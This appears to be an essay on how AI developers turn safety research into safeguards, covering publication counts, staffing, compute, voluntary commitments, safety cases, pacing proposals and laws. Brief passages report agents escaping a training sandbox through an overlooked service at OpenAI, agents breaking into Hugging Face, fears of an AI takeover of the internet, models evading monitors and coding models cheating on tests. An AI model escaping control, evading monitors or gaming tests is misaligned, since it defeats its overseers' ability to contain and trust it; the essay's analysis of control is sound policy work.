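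The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises existing research. More than 30 people wrote it, and reviewers from governments, companies and civil society commented on drafts. It reports that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

They also count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A framework describes how a company plans to manage risks, so the count doesn't measure how many of the planned safeguards are running. A summary of existing research also contains little information about safeguards that nobody has written up.

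Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is hard to place on any such list. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use probes that read a model's internal calculations and need little computing power, and Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, is to bring in interpretability researchers to monitor and debug training runs, according to thezvi. These uses are narrow. A probe can flag a suspicious request even if nobody understands how the model would have answered it.

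### What researchers publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They covered five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the 9,439 papers, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability.

The companies wrote 383 of the safety papers and the universities 795. The totals are slightly unclear, because the paper's figures for "all" generative AI research add up to 9,439 only if the safety papers are counted separately. If they are, safety made up 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. If the "all" figures already include the safety papers, the shares are 18% and 13%. Either way, safety was a larger share of the companies' published research than of the universities'.

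Much less of the research dealt with problems that products cause in use. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered what Strauss and colleagues call high-stakes areas, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, made-up answers and copyright. Company research increasingly focused on training and testing models before release.

To get these figures, the team took papers from OpenAlex, a public database, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They sorted the papers by title and abstract with help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, and used keyword searches to identify the high-stakes areas. The 4% only approximates the share of papers that study deployed systems, because the keywords could match a laboratory test of a model's medical knowledge and miss a study of how a coding assistant fails at real companies.

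Strauss and colleagues didn't search Meta's website, and they left out system cards. Their count also stops before the 2026 trials of filters on real traffic. The count shows that companies published little about deployed systems, but they may have done more in private. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that companies revise their models in response to attacks by testers and feedback from users.

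Outsiders can't easily fill the gap because only the developer has the conversation logs and the reports of what went wrong. Strauss and colleagues propose giving researchers structured access to this data, with legal protection for companies that provide it.

They also point to a second adoption step, after the developer has finished its own work. When another company builds a product on a model through an API, it may not get all the safeguards in the developer's own chatbot and has to add some itself. Strauss and colleagues found "little to no published research" on how widely or how well companies do this. A developer could adopt a finding within a month while most people who use its model through other companies' products remain unprotected.

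### Research that developers keep to themselves

Publication counts leave out safety research that developers don't publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post that collects statements from current and former staff, confidently concludes that the leading developers keep some safety research internal. Its author is much less sure why they do so, and calls parts of the post speculative.

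Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". He was describing work on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and prompt injection. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk is published. Both may be right, in which case the unpublished research is largely the work closest to product safeguards, which is also the work other developers could use soonest.

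Steven Adler said he had met resistance at OpenAI when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. An Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

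The best evidence on Google DeepMind is an April 2025 Financial Times article, which reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. The article doesn't establish how much safety research the embargo delayed, since the embargo covered strategic papers in general.

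These accounts are good evidence that unpublished safety research exists, but poor evidence of how much there is, because they come from people the author could reach or who had already spoken in public, and most concern one company. Many of the likely reasons for not publishing are harmless. Writing a paper takes time, and a string of small engineering improvements may not seem worth one. Publishing some results would help attackers or speed up rivals' work on capabilities.

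A company may also decide not to publish a safeguard that works but costs too much, because people could ask why the company doesn't use it. The post raises this as a possibility and gives no confirmed example. If this happens, outsiders will hear mostly about safeguards that developers could afford, and will underestimate how often cost prevents adoption.

Secrecy does little to slow the developer that made the finding, but it delays everyone else. In the earlier timing example, validation, engineering and approval took five months. A rival that must first wait out a six-month embargo needs eleven months, and repeating the six months of research itself would be no faster. Outside researchers also lose time because they have to guess what the companies have already tried.

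On the other hand, a company that has to do its own research may understand a safeguard better and build it into its products more carefully. Ideas also leak. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the post's author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which mostly helps companies whose employees know one another.

Developers also have a formal channel. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. Judging by its public description, the agreement doesn't appear to cover fixes, so a company could learn from a rival that models have started to evade a monitor and still have to develop its own fix.

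Informal contact may have become riskier since then. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, which they dispute.

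Nobody outside OpenAI can settle that from the public statements. Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the firings to cut ties with METR hasn't come true so far. METR was among the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. But the three also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which could happen whichever side is right, because employees who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

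### Models that stay inside the company

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading developers. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

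The results section gives a weaker figure. Of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question, ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments, so "about half" is the safer summary. Counting all six as partly expecting internal use would bring the total only to 16. The difference may come from how the team sorted the answers, partly with Claude.

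The sample is also small and far from random. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who find the subject important were probably more willing to spend an hour taking part.

The participants' reasons are more useful than the totals. In 12 interviews, researchers argued that a company wouldn't want to give rivals a tool that speeds up their work. In ten, they mentioned scarce computing power, which a company might prefer to use for its own research. The main counterargument, also raised in ten interviews, was that developers need revenue and investors.

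By October 2026 developers were holding back some of their best models. Head Topics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses* lists Anthropic's Mythos, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported reason was safety for Astra, at least, whereas most participants who predicted that developers would withhold models expected them to do so for commercial reasons. Whatever the reason, the developer's own staff have to do more of the work of replicating findings.

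### How many people work on safety

The London firm Glass.ai estimated for a 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The 373 made up about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles because the companies wouldn't provide numbers. It counted generously, including temporary fellows and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", but it must have missed employees with no public profile. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic objected that all its key teams work on safety, which is "not siloed into one function".

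Anthropic has a point, because adoption depends heavily on engineers who train models and build products, and few of them would call themselves safety staff. Eric Wallace, who helped lead both the research on the instruction hierarchy and the model that first used it, could reasonably be counted in either group. But even if Glass.ai found only half of the people it was looking for, the true share would still be below 7%. A company that wants to correct this impression could publish its own count of safety staff and the definition it used.

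Small teams can also achieve a lot. According to the same column, the core team behind DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding had roughly a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000. A safety team of that size could produce an excellent finding, but it would struggle to replicate the finding and to build and maintain safeguards for every product.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can), and that only about 16 remained that August. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers a much narrower kind of work than Glass.ai's count, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show a trend.

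Reorganisations also make staffing figures harder to interpret. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improving AI all report to its head of safety. Both descriptions could fit the same arrangement. A list of team names doesn't show whether those leaders can still delay a launch, which is what matters for adoption.

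### How much computing power goes to safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, formed to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Within a year the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

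The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and was spread over four years. If the company's supply has since grown tenfold, the full 20% would equal 2% of what it has now.

In September 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing power from training new models to safety work, according to Head Topics. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, later told Time that safety concerns limited development as much as access to data centres did.

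If Chen's figure is right, the shift alone exceeds the 3% that Shlegeris assumed for a safety team in a company that mostly ignores it. But Chen described only a change, and OpenAI's starting level isn't public. It is also unclear what "safety work" includes. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, so if it covered between a quarter and a half of the company's computing, that overhead alone would be 5% to 10% of the total. In that case OpenAI would be using much more computing to run safeguards and perhaps no more to find new ones.

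That could still be good news for adoption, since a safeguard protects people only if the company pays to run it, but it would make little difference to automated safety research. A single percentage doesn't distinguish between the two, and OpenAI is the only source for it.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, grades developers' safety practices. No company got more than a C+ in the July 2026 index, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments.

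An index like this makes it easier to compare companies and to notice when one changes a policy without announcing it. But each grade is a judgement, and the institute has a known position on how fast AI should develop. An overall grade also combines things that matter in different ways. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy without changing its safeguards, and it would get no credit for installing an excellent monitor that it didn't disclose.

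### Following findings to adoption

None of these surveys and counts follows a sample of findings through to adoption. Researchers could reasonably start with the 1,178 papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, draw 200 at random, and search system cards and later papers for signs that each was used within two years of publication.

Suppose they found ten adoptions, or 5%. With sampling error alone, the true rate of documented adoption could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. If developers document only half of what they adopt, the actual adoption rate would be twice the documented rate, and a search of public records couldn't detect the difference. Embedded assessors could check some of the undocumented cases, but those now starting work at OpenAI are there to examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use.

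A low rate also wouldn't prove that developers neglect research, because many papers offer competing answers to the same problem. If ten groups each publish a defence against prompt injection and a developer adopts the best one, only 10% of the findings have led to a safeguard, yet the developer may have done what it should. To distinguish this from neglect, researchers would have to group the papers by problem and check whether the developer used any good remedy for each.

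## Company commitments, waiting periods and laws

A developer may know of a good safeguard but not use it, or may intend to use it but run out of time. Rules could help with both problems by requiring developers to adopt safeguards and to hold models back until the safeguards are ready. But developers wrote many of the existing rules themselves and can change them.

### If-then commitments

In a typical if-then commitment, a developer promises that if tests show a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer won't release the model without filters that block such help. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other leading developers then wrote their own, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

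The threshold sets a deadline for safety researchers. Suppose a model reaches it by completing tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the developer's best model can complete four-hour tasks. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model will reach the threshold in eight months. The eleven-month process from the timing example would finish three months late, and the developer would have to hold the model back until then. If research were ten times faster, the safeguard would be ready more than two months early.

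The deadline also gives the rest of the company a reason to help. A late safeguard would otherwise be mainly the safety team's problem, but under the commitment, a product manager who wants to launch on time may lend the team some engineers.

But the company that runs the test also loses money from any delay, so it has a reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold. CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold and added the measures as a precaution.

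The same launch showed how a commitment can lapse. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of protection by the time a model reached the third, so that researchers would know the next target. By the time Opus 4 became the first model at the third level, Obsolete found, the policy had capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history.

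Anthropic has revised its policy often, which Karnofsky would count in its favour. But the missing evaluations show that a company revising its policy can remove a difficult task instead of completing it.

### Anthropic's February 2026 policy change

In the original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on openness, with published roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports.

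Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests for dangerous capabilities had often given ambiguous results, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but told Time that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the new policy, danger could rise a little with each report without ever reaching a point that requires a decision, whereas crossing a threshold under the old policy could halt development.

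The condition about leads will often release a company from pausing, because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart. In the example above, the developer needed a three-month pause. A company six months ahead could pause that long and still be in front, but a company one month ahead would be free to continue without the safeguard. The deadline for safety research is therefore weakest in a close race, when teams are most tempted to cut corners.

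In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company would break under pressure offers little protection, and outsiders are better off knowing that in advance. Anthropic has also slowed down without being obliged to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Amodei's account of holding back the Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought the delay had probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. It began at about the same time as the company gave up a pledge to pause. But a voluntary delay gives researchers no deadline to plan around, because nobody outside the leadership knows when the next one will come or how long it will last.

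### Safety cases for training runs

Under an if-then commitment, work continues unless a test reveals danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the work is safe enough before it may continue. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning runs. A delay in the research needed for a safety case would then delay the run.

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that somebody can check, each of which needs its own evidence. For a training run, the large claim might be that the agents won't harm anyone outside the company. It could rest on claims that the agents can't reach the internet, that a monitor will detect it if they do, and that staff can stop the run before any damage is done.

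The 20 September escape at OpenAI shows that such evidence would have to include attempts to get past the barriers, because a list of them wouldn't have revealed the service that everyone had overlooked. A drill could also have exposed the broken automatic stop beforehand with little effort.

Evidence about the monitor is harder to get. To conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one escape attempt in 100, testers need about 300 independent attempts without a miss. If one team writes all 300, the attempts may be too similar to count as independent. The result is also weaker evidence if the agents recognise the test.

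*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments that a developer can make, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, and that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. Inability is the easiest to support with today's tests, but that argument gets weaker as models become more capable. If OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking, it can hardly argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe that way, so it has to rely on controls and trustworthiness, where the research is less mature.

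A developer that writes and approves its own safety case can convince itself that a flawed case is sound. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared norms on looking for flaws in safety cases before a model's first use, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This scrutiny would help most if the people doing it didn't work for the team that wants to start the run.

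### What Amodei wants the extra time for

In September, Amodei explained why he now wanted to slow down, though he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He said the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, because they couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Current models can do both, so researchers now have something to study. Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

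He had changed his mind about the urgency because AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists "operational excellence", alignment with human values, interpretability and longer testing as the co-founder's uses for the time. Interpretability is mostly research, and nobody can promise results within a year. A few months can make a real difference to operational excellence, which means running known safeguards properly, something OpenAI failed to do in June and July.

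Amodei proposed three steps to gain time. Each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two require cooperation from rivals and governments, and some agreements between competitors may be illegal without government support.

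Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a year or two is far too little. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems helping the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international deal. The disagreement is largely about how much alignment research remains to be done. If Lifland is right, a well-used year might still improve safeguards for the next few models without making superintelligence safe.

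### Six weeks and fourteen days

In his second essay, dated 30 November, Amodei described what Anthropic was doing alone. The company was postponing its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems. Mathur adds that Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January, he will extend the delay.

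Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the year or two he hoped for in September, and less than a third of the five months that validation, engineering and approval took in the timing example. That is long enough for the work Anthropic described, which is mostly repairs and better training data, but too short for a new line of research to reach production.

The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers won't use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. They may use it for safety, alignment and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend that wait. It also reports that Amodei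 presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

How much a wait slows development depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, they could use it to do 14 days of old-model work in 11.7 days. A 14-day wait would therefore delay them by 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait would delay them by seven days.

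| How much faster researchers work with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A waiting period therefore slows development most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei worries about. METR found signs of this in its review of Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Tech Trenches adds that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

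The exemption may matter more than the delay, because it lets safety researchers use the strongest model two weeks before capabilities researchers can. If automated safety research works, this gives safety research a small head start with every new model. Two weeks is enough to run many experiments but probably not to validate them. The proposed 60 to 90 days would cover the two months of validation in the timing example, but not engineering and approval as well.

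Deciding which work counts as safety is difficult. If agents build a better training environment that stops a coding model from cheating on its tests, the model becomes safer and probably also a better programmer. Inoculation prompting and learning from human preferences also improved both safety and capabilities. A strict rule would therefore exclude some of the most useful safety work, while a loose one would allow a good deal of capabilities research.

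### Whether outsiders can verify a delay

Anthropic is the main source for the original November date, the new January date and the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the first date or will see training begin. The blogger, who runs coding agents every day, compares the 14-day rule to written instructions for an agent, which the agent may ignore unless software enforces them. Amodei's essay mentions that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but the blogger found no promise that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log of who used the model.

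There is some independent reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in its S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, as a postponement of more than a month to protect its weights against theft. A company that lies in a prospectus faces legal consequences, and even the blog post's author accepts that something was postponed. But the S-1 also weakens the idea that Anthropic has bound itself to a slower pace. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement there that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

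Despite the delay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

Embedded evaluators could verify much of this if they had the right records. A developer could give them its training schedule before announcing any delay and let them see which computing jobs used a new model during a waiting period. Neither requires publishing trade secrets. However, thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

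### Testing the "race to the top"

Amodei's hope that rivals will adopt published safety methods is one part of what he calls a "race to the top". Another is competition for staff. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar influence.

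Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of a commitment spreading from one company to another. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September. OpenAI soon promised the same, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and its agreements with outside assessors followed in November. Safety policies also spread after Anthropic published the first one in 2023.

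Both examples have other possible explanations. The British government was asking developers for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI's timing more than its decision.

The evidence is weaker for technical methods. Learning from human preferences did spread through the industry, but companies had commercial reasons to want it. The first documented users of the instruction hierarchy and inoculation prompting had worked on the research themselves. Google's and Anthropic's probes look more like parallel work than copying.

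Recruits can also reward only the practices they can see. An applicant can find out whether a company admits outside evaluators, but not whether its monitors cover its hacking tests. The race to the top therefore probably works better for policies and public promises than for maintaining a filter. thezvi adds that applicants may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would mislead rivals about its importance.

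Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The weaker commitments that the Future of Life Institute found at four developers may have spread in a similar way. None of this proves imitation, but if companies watch each other closely, they should influence each other toward weaker commitments as well as stronger ones.

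Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore has to spread safeguards faster than it shortens the time available to build them, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Pachocki's common limits

A week before Amodei's second essay, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a shared measure of progress and published OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For N tokens, its logarithm is

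log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37% (as a geometric mean), and a score of 0.76 means 47%.

According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI disclosed scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Strong abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects other abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks that AI could cause a surge of basic advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and that monitoring won't keep up.

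He proposes an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity score until their ability to monitor and understand models had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This would give researchers a clear target, and no company would fall behind by waiting for them. Developers also see perplexity fall during training, so they would know they were close to the limit before the model could do anything dangerous.

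However, perplexity can miss large gains in capability. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress in between came from post-training. Developers who stopped at a perplexity limit could keep making their models more capable through post-training. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, but he hasn't specified the combination.

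Companies are also difficult to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and has access to the same test text. The proposal also lacks a milestone, a way to measure it and someone to verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. Without a milestone, researchers don't yet know what they have to deliver.

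In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) raises the same complaint about pacing in general, arguing that nobody knows how it would work and that politicians will choose a bad version if experts don't prepare a good one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for automating AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Safety teams would then gain computing power and staff as well as time. Fist and colleagues aren't sure, however, that pacing would do more good than harm.

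### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use current methods to manage serious risks. California's SB 53 calls for a published plan for managing them, and Illinois's SB 315 calls for an audit.

The European Commission published the code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to meet duties under the AI Act that have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires state-of-the-art risk management. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its remaining risks acceptable, and they generally also need outside evaluators.

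This standard comes closest to a duty to adopt research, because it rises as methods improve. If a new monitor becomes the state of the art, a signatory can't rely indefinitely on the old one. But somebody has to decide when that has happened. A method that works on a small open model may fail on a developer's own model, and the developer has the best evidence of whether it does. The developer can also argue that its own product doesn't need a rival's expensive filter.

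California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must explain significant changes to the plan and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

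SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers. A developer that promises little therefore needs to do little to comply, though the public can read what it promised. Publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic, by comparison, raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, according to ABC News.

A legal duty can also make promises more modest. thezvi criticises Anthropic for writing a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A cautious lawyer would recommend separate documents, because the company can then set ambitious goals in its policy without risking a fine for missing them. But this also lets Anthropic weaken that policy without changing the plan it filed under the law.

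Audits like those SB 315 requires address a different weakness, which is that outsiders can't tell whether a company follows its plan. Before July 2026, an auditor could have asked OpenAI whether its monitors covered every test of hacking ability. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its plan will pass one that faithfully carries out a poor plan. To help get known remedies adopted, the auditor would also have to ask which ones the plan leaves out.

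None of the three does much to turn the prompt-injection paper into a working safeguard. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the EU's safety chapter is also about large-scale harm. An attack that emails one user's files to a stranger falls well below that scale. For ordinary product failures, developers answer mostly to customers, the courts, and general consumer and privacy law.

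Amodei's proposed federal law would go further than SB 53. Diario TI reports that companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block training, internal use or release, and could also stop a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. This would turn the if-then commitment into a legal duty and remove the exception for companies without a lead, since their American rivals would have to wait too. Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

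He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which Politico reported on in October, was much weaker, according to Tech Trenches. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk on roughly the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text became public, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws.
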